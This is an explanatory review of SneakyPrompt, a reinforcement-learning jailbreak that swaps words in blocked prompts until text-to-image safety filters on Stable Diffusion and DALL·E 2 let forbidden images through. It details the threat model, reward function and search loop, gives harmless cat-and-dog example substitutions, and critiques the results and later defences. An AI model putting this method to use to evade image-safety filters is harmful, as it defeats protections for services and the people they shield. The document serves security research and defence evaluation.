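# SneakyPrompt: reinforcement-learning jailbreaks of text-to-image safety filters

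## How image safety filters work and how SneakyPrompt attacks them

SneakyPrompt is an automated attack on the safety filters of text-to-image models, which generate an image from a written description called a prompt. A safety filter checks the prompt, the generated image or both, and blocks forbidden content, mostly NSFW ("not safe for work") content, meaning sexual, violent or otherwise disturbing material. SneakyPrompt starts with a prompt that the filter blocks, swaps some of its words, sends the altered version to the model and scores the result. It repeats this until the model produces the kind of image the filter is meant to block. Yang, Hui and colleagues (2023), in *SneakyPrompt*, used it against Stability AI's openly released Stable Diffusion and against DALL·E 2, which OpenAI ran as a closed online service. They describe it as the first automated attack on such filters.

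Yuchen Yang, Bo Hui, Haolin Yuan and Yinzhi Cao of Johns Hopkins University and Neil Gong of Duke University wrote the SneakyPrompt paper. They first posted it on 20 May 2023 and last revised it that November. The *Agenda* (2024) of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the main academic conferences on computer security, lists their talk in San Francisco on 20 May 2024. They told OpenAI and Stability AI what they had found. OpenAI did not reply, and Stability AI was interested in developing stronger filters with them.

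### From prompt to image

A text-to-image model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its text encoder then turns the tokens into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the text, so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. Stable Diffusion's text encoder comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images and their captions. CLIP also has an image encoder, and both encoders place their output in the same embedding space, which makes it possible to measure how well a picture matches a sentence (Boykis, 2022, *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*). The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings when they are treated as arrows. It is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

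The image begins as random noise, which a network removes gradually over many steps. *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) lists the network's inputs in Stable Diffusion as the noisy picture so far, the step number and the embedding of the prompt. The picture is a compressed code until a decoder turns it into pixels at the end. The embedding enters through cross-attention layers, a feature of the original design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). These layers determine which parts of the prompt influence which regions of the image, according to the review *From Noise to Nuance* (2024). Without the text, the model would still produce pictures, but users couldn't control what they showed. *SDXL* (2023), a later version, kept this arrangement and added a second text encoder.

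Because the image depends on the prompt's embedding, an attacker can use words that make no sense to a person and still get a recognisable cat, provided their embedding steers the removal of noise towards cats. The image also depends on the random starting noise, so the same prompt produces a different picture each time. Users of online services typically cannot control this noise.

### What the filters check

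Yang and colleagues found no existing classification of safety filters, so they made one, based on what each filter examines.

A text-based filter checks the prompt before the model generates an image. The simplest version is a list of forbidden words. Others measure how close the prompt's embedding is to the embeddings of forbidden phrases, or use a classifier to separate sensitive text from harmless text. A newer filter, described in *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026), adds a small network on top of CLIP's text embedding and compares the prompt with whole sets of benign and harmful concepts, while older filters compared it with one concept at a time.

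An image-based filter checks the generated image, typically with a classifier trained on labelled examples of sensitive and harmless images. A text-image-based filter combines text and image embeddings. Yang and colleagues place Stable Diffusion's own filter in this group, although the "text" it uses is a set of forbidden concepts that the developers embedded in advance, not the user's prompt.

The developers did not document this filter, but its code was public, and Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out from it what happens. Once the model has generated an image, CLIP's image encoder computes the image's embedding. The filter compares this with 17 stored text embeddings, one for each forbidden concept, and each concept has a threshold of its own. The rule is to block the image if, for any concept i from 1 to 17,

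cos(image embedding, embedding of concept i) > threshold i

and the user then gets a black rectangle. There are also three "special care" concepts, all of them depictions of children. If an image comes close to one of these, the filter lowers the other 17 thresholds and so becomes stricter.

The code contained the 17 embeddings without the words behind them. Rando and colleagues recovered 15 of the concepts exactly and the other two almost exactly. All 17 concern sexual content rather than violence or gore, so violent images passed the filter without any attack. Rando and colleagues also got sexual images past the filter with prompts they wrote by hand, and SneakyPrompt automates this kind of work.

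The same filter also blocks harmless pictures. Boykis got a black rectangle when trying to generate a picture of a dolphin. Rando and colleagues tried an innocent prompt about one well-known politician, and the filter blocked 8 of 15 attempts. When they put other people in the same scene, it blocked none. They attribute this to CLIP, which happens to place pictures of that politician near one of the forbidden concepts. An embedding reflects what tends to go together in the training data, so closeness to a forbidden concept is only a rough sign that an image violates a rule.

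Much less is public about DALL·E 2's filter. Yang and colleagues report that it covers 11 categories, including hate, harassment, sexual content and self-harm, but they list its type as unknown.

### What the attacker can and cannot do

In 2022, anyone with a good enough graphics card could download Stable Diffusion and run it without a filter. An attack on filters therefore matters mainly when people use a model through a company's service, and Yang and colleagues wrote their threat model (their assumptions about the attacker) for that case.

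SneakyPrompt assumes closed-box access. The attacker can send any prompt and gets back either an image or a sign that the filter blocked the request, such as a black picture. The attacker can't see the service's own embedding of the prompt or the model's gradients, which would show directly how a change in the input changes the output. The number of queries is also limited, because services charge for them.

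The attacker runs a public text encoder locally, which the paper calls the shadow text encoder, and can query it for free as often as needed. For Stable Diffusion, this can be the model's own encoder, which is public. DALL·E 2 uses a version of CLIP that OpenAI has not released, so the attacker substitutes a public CLIP encoder and assumes that different CLIP encoders arrange meanings in much the same way.

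These powers are modest, roughly those of a paying customer with a decent computer. The attacker can also re-use a prompt that has already passed the filter, whether the attacker or someone else found it. Yang and colleagues treat re-use as the normal case because it needs no new search. Their threat model favours the attacker in one respect, because it doesn't include a service that notices a customer sending dozens of variations on a blocked prompt and closes the account.

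### What counts as an adversarial prompt

The paper's formal definition needs only a little notation. Let M be the model, M(p) the image it generates from prompt p, and F the filter, with F(M, p) = 1 if the filter blocks and F(M, p) = 0 if it does not. Take a target prompt p_t, which the filter blocks, so that F(M, p_t) = 1. Another prompt p_a is then an adversarial prompt relative to p_t on two conditions:

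1. F(M, p_a) = 0, so the altered prompt passes the filter.
2. M(p_a) has visual content similar to that of M(p_t).

The second condition is needed because every harmless prompt passes the filter. Without it, a program could succeed by replacing the forbidden word with any harmless one and getting a harmless picture.

The definition works only if F stands for the filter's verdict, which may be wrong. Yang and colleagues write that F = 0 indicates an image without sensitive content, but if that were literally true, no attack could succeed, because any image that got through would be harmless. Whether the image is actually forbidden therefore depends entirely on the second condition.

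That condition is hard to check from outside because the filter blocks M(p_t), so the attacker cannot compare the new image with it. SneakyPrompt instead compares the new image with the text of the target prompt, using CLIP's image encoder for the image and the shadow text encoder for the text. CLIP's similarity score replaces a human viewer during the search, and the experiments have to show how reliable it is in that role.

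### The search

Yang and colleagues illustrate the method with cats and dogs to avoid showing readers unsafe images. They placed a modified copy of Stable Diffusion's filter behind DALL·E 2 and set it to block both animals, so prompts such as "I couldn't resist petting the adorable little cat" were forbidden.

SneakyPrompt first computes the embedding of that sentence on the attacker's computer, which it needs to do only once. A small neural network, the policy network, then proposes a replacement for the blocked word. The program inserts it, leaving the rest of the sentence unchanged, and sends the altered prompt to the online model. If the filter blocks the prompt, the policy network receives a penalty and proposes another replacement. If the model returns an image, the program measures how similar the image is to the original sentence and gives the policy network that similarity as a reward.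 The search repeats these steps until the similarity reaches a set threshold. If the queries run out first, or the search stalls, the program returns the best prompt it has found.

SneakyPrompt changed the cat sentence to "I couldn't resist petting the adorable little glucose", from which DALL·E 2 generated a cat that the filter let through. In another sentence, SneakyPrompt replaced the word for the cat with "gregory faced wright", giving "The tabby gregory faced wright stretched out lazily on the windowsill". It replaced the words for dogs in two other prompts with "maintenance" and "dangerous think walt".

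Apart from the word "glucose", each sentence in the demonstration still points to the animal. One prompt keeps the word "tabby", another has a wet nose nuzzling its owner's hand, and in a third something growls at a stranger. The demonstration therefore does not establish that "glucose" is a code word for cats. The news article *AI Art Generators Can Be Manipulated to Generate Inappropriate Content* reports a similar caution from Cao, that "glucose" might not mean "cat" in other surroundings. An attacker only needs the picture and has no reason to care which words produce it. To separate the effect of "glucose" from that of the other words, a useful control would have been the same sentences with the animal deleted, which the demonstration does not include.

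SneakyPrompt uses reinforcement learning (learning from trial and reward) to reduce the number of queries it needs. Against Stable Diffusion's own filter, it needed about ten queries per prompt on average, compared with more than a thousand for random guessing.

### The reward and the loss

Let Q be the largest number of queries the attacker will send. For query number q, Yang and colleagues define the reward r as

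r = similarity between the image and the target prompt, if the filter passes query q

r = −q/(10Q), if the filter blocks query q

They scale the similarity to lie between 0 and 1. A pass therefore never earns a negative reward, and a block always does.

After each query the program adjusts the policy network so as to reduce a quantity called the loss:

loss = −r · ln P(C)

C is the set of replacement tokens the network has just proposed, and P(C) is the probability it assigned to that proposal. Since P(C) lies between 0 and 1, ln P(C) is negative and −ln P(C) is positive. Reducing the loss therefore raises P(C) when r is positive, making the network more likely to propose similar replacements again, and lowers P(C) when r is negative.

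As a made-up example, suppose the network gave its proposal a probability of 0.01 and the reward was 0.20. The loss is then 0.20 × 4.61, or about 0.92. Raising the probability to 0.02 lowers the loss to about 0.78. If the filter instead blocked the proposal and the reward was −0.05, the loss would start at about −0.23, and halving the probability to 0.005 would lower the loss to about −0.26.

The paper's main experiments used Q = 60 and a stopping threshold of 0.26. With those values, 10Q is 600, and four possible outcomes look like this:

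| Outcome of a query | Reward | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked at query 6 | −6/600 = −0.01 | The proposal becomes slightly less likely; the search continues |
| Blocked at query 30 | −30/600 = −0.05 | The same, with five times the weight; the search continues |
| Passed, similarity 0.20 | 0.20 | The proposal becomes more likely; the search continues |
| Passed, similarity 0.27 | 0.27 | The similarity is above 0.26; the search ends |

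Even at query 60 the penalty is only −0.1, so a middling pass at 0.20 carries at least twice the weight of any block. The imbalance makes sense because a block gives the program little information. The black picture is the same however close the prompt came to passing, so the penalty depends only on how late in the search the block comes. A pass returns an image, which gives the program a graded score to improve on.

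A threshold of 0.26 is strict, even though the scale runs to 1. When Yang and colleagues removed Stable Diffusion's filter and generated images directly from their target prompts, the images had an average CLIP score of only 0.298 against those prompts. To meet the threshold, the search must therefore find an image that matches the target prompt nearly as well, by CLIP's measure, as an image generated from that prompt without the filter.

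SneakyPrompt also tests a reward that the attacker's own computer calculates by comparing the text of the altered prompt with that of the target prompt. This saves online queries because the program can discard weak candidates before sending them. However, the final image matches the target less closely because the reward no longer depends on any image.

### Why such prompts might exist

Yang and colleagues explain the attack geometrically. Every prompt is a point in the text embedding space, and a filter of any type divides that space into a region of prompts it blocks and a region of prompts it passes. They suppose that prompts with similar NSFW meanings form a ball. If the boundary between the two regions cuts through the ball, the attacker wants the prompts in the part of the ball that the filter passes. The similarity score keeps the search near the ball, while the penalties push it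 across the boundary.

This is only an intuition. The paper does not prove that prompts with the same meaning form a ball or any other connected region, or that a given filter's boundary must cross that region. We also can't infer from it how large the permitted part is, or whether sixty attempts at swapping words are enough to reach it. The intuition fits text-based filters best, since they always give the same result for the same prompt. The boundary is blurred for an image-based filter, because the same prompt can produce an image that passes and, from different starting noise, one that does not.

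The SneakyPrompt paper offers measurements in support. It puts each filter's output on a scale where anything above 0.5 counts as NSFW. On every filter measured, the target prompts averaged above 0.5 and the adversarial prompts below it, while similarity to the target fell only a little. These results agree with the picture but are weak evidence for it, because the search selects prompts that pass the filter and score high on similarity. The averages would come out this way whatever shape the region had.

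Stable Diffusion's own filter constrains the attacker more than a word list does. The image's CLIP embedding has to be close to that of the target sentence, but not too close to any of the 17 concepts stored in the filter. A word list doesn't check the image, so once the forbidden words are gone, the search can focus on making the image match the target sentence.

In this picture, the obvious repair is to move the boundary outwards until the whole ball lies on the blocked side. Stable Diffusion's code has a number that makes the filter stricter, but in the excerpt that Boykis reprints, the programmers warn that raising it will block more benign images. The filter already blacks out images of dolphins, so there is little room to make it stricter. Another repair, concept erasure, changes the model's own parameters so that it can no longer depict a given concept. Yang and colleagues argue that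 their search would work against this too, because it needs only prompts and results, but they have not tested it.

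## What the experiments found

Yang and colleagues published their results in 2023, and the figures describe the models and filters of that time. They used ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, to write 200 target prompts, following a method for generating NSFW text that they found on Reddit. They also had it write 100 prompts about cats and dogs for the harmless demonstration.

Most of the tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4, which the researchers combined with six filters, one at a time:

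- Stable Diffusion's own filter
- a list of forbidden words
- a text classifier, a small language model that its developer trained on Reddit posts
- an image classifier, which sorts pictures into two sexual categories and a normal one
- a CLIP image classifier, which sorts the CLIP embeddings of pictures into safe and unsafe
- a cat and dog classifier, for the demonstration

They then attacked DALL·E 2 with its own undisclosed filter, through OpenAI's paid programming interface.

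The experiments measured the number of queries each search needed and the bypass rate, which is the share of adversarial prompts that pass the filter. In practice, the denominator must be all the prompts the search returned, whether or not they passed. The paper's formal definition counts a prompt as adversarial only if it passes, so under that definition the rate would always be 100%.

The third measure, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), covers the content of the images. An image-recognition network called Inception turns every picture into a list of numbers, and FID compares the lists from two sets of pictures:

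FID = |m₁ − m₂|² + Tr(S₁ + S₂ − 2(S₁S₂)^½)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the averages of the two sets, S₁ and S₂ are their covariance matrices, which record how the numbers vary together, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Two identical sets score 0. For reference, Yang and colleagues report that images Stable Diffusion generated from the target prompts with no filter scored 113 against a collection of more than 40,000 real NSFW images, while pictures of cats and dogs scored 299 against the same collection.

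### How many prompts got through

| Filter | Target prompts blocked before the attack | Bypass rate | Average queries | Bypass rate on re-use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's own | 63% | 100% | 9.51 | 69.35% |
| Word list | 100% | 100% | 2.26 | 100% |
| Text classifier | 94% | 78.84% | 19.65 | 100% |
| Image classifier | 75% | 100% | 17.18 | 71.52% |
| CLIP image classifier | 82% | 100% | 22.28 | 69.71% |
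| Cat and dog classifier | 81% | 99.43% | 17.25 | 59.25% |
| Average of these six | 82.5% | 96.37% | 14.68 | 78.3% |
| DALL·E 2's own | 100% | 57.15% | 24.49 | 100% |

Of the six filters tested on Stable Diffusion, the text classifier blocked the largest share of prompts, but nearly four in five still got through. The averages barely change without the cat and dog classifier, which is unrelated to NSFW content. The bypass rate becomes 95.8% and the number of queries 14.2.

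Stable Diffusion's own filter blocked only 63% of the target prompts before they were altered. Yang and colleagues don't say whether they excluded the other 37% when they measured the attack. Their analysis of filter scores covers all 200 prompts, so the 100% in the second column may well include prompts that needed no attack. The filter probably missed so many because it ignores violence, as Rando and colleagues had already shown. In *Unsafe Diffusion* (2023), Qu, Shen and colleagues tested the filter on generated images that three people had labelled, and it caught only 52% of those labelled unsafe. The study's broad definition of unsafe included hateful and political images, which the filter was never meant to catch, but getting past this filter was still not much of an achievement.

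The DALL·E 2 result is more impressive because the filter blocked every one of the target prompts, and SneakyPrompt still got 57.15% through. If the average of 24.49 queries includes failed searches, the attacker needed about 43 queries per successful prompt, which is still a small number. The percentage is a little odd, since 57.15% of 200 prompts would be 114.3. It must be an average over several runs or a percentage of some other total, and the paper doesn't give the count.

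### Using a prompt again

Yang and colleagues measured re-use by resending the prompts that had passed. Both text filters let 100% through again, because their result for a given prompt doesn't change until someone updates the filter. For the text classifier, that 100% covers only the 78.84% of prompts that got through the first time.

When prompts are re-used, the filters that check the image let about 70% of them through again, or 59% for cats and dogs. The rest fail because new random noise produces images that cross the filter's threshold. A search ends when one prompt and one draw of noise produce an image that passes, so the 100% bypass rates partly reflect lucky draws. The re-use rate better describes the prompt itself. The difference matters little to the attacker, because at a 70% chance per attempt an image takes about 1.4 queries on average, compared with 10 to 22 for a new search.

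On DALL·E 2, re-used prompts bypassed the filter every time. A filter that checks only the prompt would behave this way, which suggests that the prompt check did most of the blocking, although Yang and colleagues list the filter's type as unknown. It is also possible, and less flattering to the attack, that the images were too mild for an image filter to block. FID gives this some support: the images from re-used prompts scored 243 against the real NSFW collection, closer to the cats and dogs at 299 than to the unfiltered images at 113. The images from the original searches had scored 187. DALL·E 2's visual style probably raises both scores, but it can't explain the rise from 187 to 243.

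### Comparison with other attacks

Yang and colleagues compared SneakyPrompt with three groups of methods on Stable Diffusion's own filter. The first group was simpler searches for replacement words: brute force, which guesses at random, and greedy and beam search, which choose words one after another by comparing texts on the attacker's computer. The second was TextFooler, TextBugger and BAE, programs built to make text classifiers err. The third was manually written prompts, some from Rando and colleagues and some from Qu and colleagues, who inserted 30 phrases into a fixed sentence.

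| Method | Bypass rate | Average queries | Bypass rate on re-use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | 100% | 9.51 | 69.35% |
| Brute force | 100% | 1,094.05 | 61.35% |
| Beam search | 87.42% | 405.26 | 46.31% |
| Greedy search | 78.21% | 189.38 | 37.14% |
| TextFooler | 99.20% | 27.56 | 29.01% |
| TextBugger | 100% | 41.45 | 38.65% |
| BAE | 93.57% | 43.31 | 26.85% |
| Hand-written prompts (Rando) | not applicable | not applicable | 33.30% |
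| Template prompts (Qu) | not applicable | not applicable | 41.17% |

Brute force also reached a 100% bypass rate, so the filter can be passed without reinforcement learning. Prompts that pass and still match the target are common enough that blind guessing finds one in roughly a thousand tries. SneakyPrompt is about 115 times faster, and its images are somewhat closer to the target, with an FID of 108 against the unfiltered images, compared with 128 for brute force.

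It is less clear how much of that speed comes from learning. The policy network starts from random settings, so its first proposals should be little better than guesses, and nine or ten results give it little to learn from. SneakyPrompt also stops early when its rewards stall or when it has replaced too much of the prompt, and Yang and colleagues credit the low query count to both early stopping and learning. They did not test early stopping without learning, which would have separated the two effects. The printed stopping rule can't be quite right, because it ends the search when three successive rewards lie on a straight line. The penalties for blocked queries always do, so any three blocked queries in a row would end the search.

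The text attacks came fairly close to SneakyPrompt on first use but fell far behind when their prompts were reused. They change as little of the prompt as they can, and Yang and colleagues think such small changes stop working when the model starts from new random noise. The text attacks' images were also less similar to the target than SneakyPrompt's, with FIDs between 149 and 166.

On DALL·E 2, TextBugger bypassed the filter 1% of the time and the other earlier attacks 0%. This is the best evidence in the paper that SneakyPrompt did something new, but several of the earlier methods were not designed to bypass DALL·E 2's filter. Rando and colleagues wrote their prompts against Stable Diffusion's filter, and reported that one of them passed it about half the time. Qu and colleagues were measuring how often models produce unsafe images when a user asks for them, so their phrases name the unsafe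 content openly, and the "DALL·E 2" they tested was a public replica with no OpenAI filter. The method by Maus and colleagues searches for meaningless words that produce ordinary images when no filter is present. SneakyPrompt's own simpler searches would have been the fairest comparison on DALL·E 2, but Yang and colleagues report no results for them.

Two further tests examined what the attacker needs to know. In the first, the attacker used the same text encoder as Stable Diffusion instead of a different one. The images came closer to the target (FID 97 instead of 108), but the bypass rate and the number of queries barely changed, so a company gains little protection by keeping its encoder secret. The second test used the text-only reward. The average number of queries fell to 2.18, but the re-use rate was lower (55.25%) and the images were further from the target (FID 149).

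### A filter for non-English words

SneakyPrompt normally draws its replacements from CLIP's vocabulary of 49,408 tokens, many of which are word fragments or foreign words. An easy defence could therefore be to block every prompt that contains a non-English word. Yang and colleagues added this check to each of the six filters and ran the search again, drawing replacements from the 10,000 most common English words instead. This is an adaptive attack, meaning one run against a particular defence, and it is a fairer test than replaying the old prompts.

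The defence had little effect. The paper reports that it lowered the attack's bypass rate by 3.75 percentage points on average and added 3.11 queries. The averages across the six filters in the paper's results table are smaller, with a drop of 0.8 points on the first pass and 2.8 points on re-use, and 2.6 extra queries, but they support the same conclusion. On the first pass, the defence helped the text classifier most, lowering the bypass rate from 78.84% to 73.61%.

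The extra check lowered the bypass rate of TextBugger, which works partly by misspelling words, from 100% to 36.38% against Stable Diffusion's own filter. The bypass rate of TextFooler, which substitutes synonyms, did not drop.

### Filter scores and image similarity

Yang and colleagues used a scale for filter scores on which anything above 0.5 counts as NSFW. The text classifier's average score fell from 0.976 for the target prompts to 0.482 for the adversarial prompts. The average fell from 0.885 to 0.473 for the CLIP image classifier, from 0.791 to 0.411 for the image classifier, and from 0.546 to 0.441 for Stable Diffusion's own filter. The word list's score, which can only be 1 or 0, fell from 1 to 0.

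Over the same prompts, the CLIP similarity between image and target prompt fell from 0.298 to between 0.267 and 0.291, and was lowest for the text classifier.

Several of the new scores are just below 0.5, since SneakyPrompt gets no reward for passing by a wide margin. A company could probably catch many of these prompts by lowering the threshold to 0.45, but an attacker could run the search again. The experiments did not measure how often the filters block harmless prompts, so they can't show how much a lower threshold would inconvenience ordinary users.

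The similarity figures are hard to interpret. The target prompts are whole sentences describing people, places and actions, and SneakyPrompt leaves most of the words unchanged, so an image could match everything except the forbidden part and still score fairly well. Judging whether 0.267 is high would require the score of a harmless picture of the same scene, which the paper doesn't include.

Images that match the target more closely are also harder to get past a filter that checks images. When Yang and colleagues raised the search's similarity threshold in steps from 0.22 to 0.30, the images came closer to the target, but the re-use rate fell because the filter detected more of them. A high bypass rate on this kind of filter is therefore partly a sign that the images match the target less closely.

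### Are larger filters safer?

Yang and colleagues conclude that filters with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) are more robust on every measure, for both first use and re-use. Their main example is the text classifier, which has 67 million parameters and the lowest bypass rate on Stable Diffusion.

The other figures don't support this. The CLIP image classifier, with 0.2 million parameters, took 22.28 queries on average to bypass, while the image classifier, with 2.3 million, took 17.18. The CLIP image classifier also took more queries than the text classifier, which is 300 times its size. Re-used prompts all passed the text classifier, the largest filter. The query counts also vary so much from prompt to prompt, with standard deviations of 10 to 18 for these three filters, that the differences between them may mean little.

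The way parameters are counted is also a problem. The 0.2 million figure covers only the small network on top of CLIP, not CLIP itself, which has well over a hundred million parameters. Stable Diffusion's own filter is listed as having none, although it can't work without CLIP. With CLIP included, that filter is one of the largest in the comparison, and it was one of the easiest to pass.

Only one of the six filters is large, so the effect of size can't be separated from the filters' other differences. The text classifier is also the only trained filter that reads the prompt, and its low bypass rate might come from that or from its training data. Testing whether size matters would take several versions of one filter that differ only in size.

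### What the measures leave out

No person counted how many of the images broke a rule. The bypass rate measures how often the filter let something through, and FID compares whole sets of images, so neither can show that a given image is forbidden. Yang and colleagues shared password-protected examples from DALL·E 2, which they describe as real NSFW images. These support the claim that the attack can work, but not that it produced forbidden images 57.15% of the time, which is how a reader would understand that figure. Having a model judge the images would not have been a safe substitute for human review, since such models often disagree with people, as Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues found in *RISE* (2026).

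The conference's reviewers had a different concern, that DALL·E 2 was the only closed-box filter tested, so there was little evidence that the attack would work on others. Their summary (the meta-review, in the paper's appendix) lists no other reservation and praises the work as a valuable step forward and a new tool for research. Yang and colleagues agreed that more tests would have strengthened the paper. They replied that many services had no well-documented programming interface or charged too much, and that they would consider testing others if access improved or they found the money. They also hoped to work with organisations that already had access to such systems.

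## Defences tested since SneakyPrompt

Yang and colleagues proposed training filters on adversarial prompts and building new kinds of safeguard. Researchers have since tested defences that examine the prompt's embedding, reword the prompt, or change the model itself.

In most of these tests, researchers replay prompts from an earlier attack against the defended model and count how many still work. This takes little work and lets them compare many defences on the same prompts. But the attacker found those prompts by searching against a different filter, before the new defence existed. A replay can therefore show that a defence fails, but not that it would stop new prompts. An adaptive attack runs the search again with the new defence in place, as a real attacker would.

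### Recognising adversarial prompts from their embeddings

In *SafeGuider*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to separate adversarial prompts from harmless ones. Stable Diffusion's text encoder adds a marker to the end of each prompt and computes an embedding for every token, including the marker. The marker's embedding draws on all the words before it, so it works as a summary of the prompt. The network takes this 768-number embedding and returns a safety score between 0 and 1.

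If the safety score is above 0.5, the prompt goes to the image model unchanged. Otherwise, SafeGuider removes tokens, looking for a version that scores at least 0.8 for safety and has a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the original. The user then gets an image based on the shortened prompt instead of a black rectangle.

The training data came from a pool of 9,275 harmless captions and 10,585 prompts from two other attack collections. It included nothing from SneakyPrompt, so SneakyPrompt's prompts tested whether the network had learned something general. Only 2.78% of them passed as safe. For ten other defences, Qi and colleagues report figures from 6.5% to 81.5%, but these mix two measures. Filters are scored by bypass rate, and altered models by the share of prompts that led to an image flagged by NudeNet, a nudity detector. Qi and colleagues give no figure for the same prompts without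 a defence.

These prompts were probably not adversarial, although Qi and colleagues describe them as attack prompts. In this test, 6.67% of them passed what appears to be the same text classifier that Yang and colleagues attacked, and 35.5% passed Stable Diffusion's own filter. Those rates are close to the 6% and 37% that Yang and colleagues reported for their target prompts before any alteration, and far below the 78.84% and 100% they reported after the attack. If these were the original requests, the 2.78% shows that SafeGuider catches plainly worded requests, but not whether it stops SneakyPrompt.

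The adaptive test is better evidence, although it started from different prompts, taken from an attack called P4D. Qi and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows everything about the model and the defence, and adapted another attack, MMA-Diffusion, to optimise these prompts against SafeGuider. With no defence, 87.22% of the P4D prompts produced images that NudeNet flagged. With SafeGuider, 0.46% of the original prompts did, and at most 1.84% did after optimisation. If the list holds 218 prompts, as seems likely from most of the percentages, that is a rise from one prompt to at most four.

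The attack had to get past SafeGuider and still produce a flagged image, and these two goals conflicted. When it aimed only at getting past SafeGuider, 7.34% of the prompts passed, but only 13.33% of those still produced a flagged image. SneakyPrompt faced the same conflict with image filters. SafeGuider held up well here, but this result covers only one kind of attack on one list, and the study did not test SneakyPrompt's own search against SafeGuider.

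SafeGuider wrongly flagged only 0.15% of a set of everyday photo captions from COCO, a standard image collection, and even those requests still got a picture. CLIP similarity between images and captions did not change. GuardT2I, the filter with the next-lowest figure on the SneakyPrompt list, refused nearly half of the same captions, and the text classifier refused 35%. A filter can look strong simply by refusing many requests. Everyday captions are an easy test, though, and requests for medical or artistic nudity would show more about which borderline requests SafeGuider flags.

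Returning a picture instead of a refusal also reduces safety. On the SneakyPrompt list, SafeGuider removed 88.52% of the nudity that NudeNet had detected, less than one would expect if it caught 97% of the prompts and blocked them. Some of the shortened prompts probably still produced nudity.

### Rewording the prompt

*DiSCO* (Zhang, Alfarra and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that needs no access to the model's internals. When a detector flags a generated image, DiSCO adds words to the end of the prompt until the model produces a safer image.

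To set it up, people label 25 safe and 25 unsafe images from the system that needs protecting. For each flagged prompt, a language model proposes possible next tokens, the image model makes a rough picture for each proposal, and CLIP compares that picture with a sample of the labelled images. The score is

J = ½ × (average similarity to the safe images) − ½ × (average similarity to the unsafe images)

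DiSCO's method is similar to SneakyPrompt's search in reverse. It keeps the four best candidates, extends each of them, and repeats this until it has added 12 tokens, which requires generating 180 rough images. The image model then generates a final image from the best candidate.

Zhang and colleagues tested this defence on 181 SneakyPrompt prompts, with NudeNet as judge. The attack success rate fell from 63.5% to 30.4% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from 35.4% to 19.2% on Flux, a newer model. It barely changed on Stable Diffusion 3, from 8.3% to 7.9%. On four versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that already had another defence, the average rate fell from 15.9% to 3.2%. However, the paper says a language model wrote the prompts, which fits SneakyPrompt's target prompts and not the altered ones. The test therefore used only the requests that the attack starts from, and neither replayed the attack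 nor adapted it to the defence.

Two details make the reductions less impressive. First, NudeNet both triggers the defence and scores the result. A service that withheld every image NudeNet flagged would therefore score 0%. Unlike that service, DiSCO returns a usable picture, but it lets some flagged images through. Second, a control experiment used 340 prompts from other attacks, all of which had produced a flagged image on the first try. After DiSCO's search, 63.1% still did, compared with 73.2% when the language model wrote a suffix without any search. Most of the improvement therefore came from adding some words and generating again, and the search contributed about ten points.

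The closest test to an adaptive one used APT, an attack that also adds words to the end of a prompt. On 931 sexual prompts, APT raised the success rate on Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 24.5% to 38.5%, and DiSCO lowered it to 12.9%, again as measured with NudeNet. APT did not optimise its prompts against DiSCO, so the test is still closer to a replay, although Zhang and colleagues say it approximates an attacker who competes with DiSCO.

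DiSCO changes a prompt only if the detector flags the image, so most harmless requests are unaffected. When Zhang and colleagues applied it to 100 harmless captions anyway, CLIP similarity fell by about 5%. If the detector wrongly flags a harmless image, the user waits between 72 and 140 seconds, compared with about three seconds normally for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The words DiSCO adds also occasionally fill the image with something that was very common in the model's training data, such as Minions.

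### Changing the model

Safety alignment is any retraining meant to prevent a model from producing harmful images. One kind, concept erasure, removes the model's ability to depict something such as nudity. The altered model still returns an image for every prompt, but the image should be harmless even if the prompt is forbidden. Some methods, such as MACE and RECE, change the network that removes the noise. Others, such as DES and AdvUnlearn, retrain the text encoder so that forbidden prompts get embeddings like those of harmless prompts.

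Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, compared such methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They replayed 124 SneakyPrompt prompts and counted the images that NudeNet flagged. They also measured what each method did to harmless requests, in three ways:

| Model | Attack success rate (NudeNet, 124 prompts) | TIFA (higher is better) | CLIP score (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
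|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 42.7% | 76.3 | 26.5 | 17.23 |
| RECE | 6.5% | 74.8 | 26.0 | 17.51 |
| MACE | 2.4% | 62.6 | 23.8 | 24.87 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.8% | 63.1 | 23.9 | 20.67 |
| DES | 0.8% | 71.6 | 25.5 | 16.23 |
| SAGE | 0.8% | 75.4 | 26.4 | 15.93 |

With 124 prompts, 0.8% is a single prompt. SAGE is the method that Yousaf and colleagues propose themselves.

FID here compares generated images with real photographs and doesn't take the prompts into account, so a model can score well with good-looking images that don't match the prompts. The CLIP score is the similarity between image and prompt, multiplied by 100, and depends mainly on the general subject. TIFA measures finer details, using 4,081 prompts and 25,829 questions about what the images should contain, such as the number and colour of objects. A model that can interpret images answers the questions, and the score is the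 percentage it gets right.

DES has a better FID than the unaltered model and a CLIP score only one point lower. But its TIFA score drops by 4.7 points overall and by 13 on questions about food, a subject unrelated to nudity. Earlier studies had reported FID and CLIP scores, which made erasure appear to have almost no side effects.

Yousaf and colleagues trace the loss to the text encoder. For a set of B harmless prompts with embeddings z₁ to z_B, they measure the spread as

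S = (1/B) × Σ |zᵢ − z̄|²

where z̄ is the average embedding. DES reduces the spread to 0.80 of its original value, and AdvUnlearn to about 0.7. When embeddings are closer together, the model has less to tell one prompt from another, and details such as number and colour go wrong. SAGE adds a penalty to the training whenever S falls below its original value, and another for changing which prompts are close neighbours. It keeps the spread at 0.96 and loses only 0.9 points on TIFA. This supports the explanation better than the correlations in the study do, because it changes the supposed cause and the effect follows.

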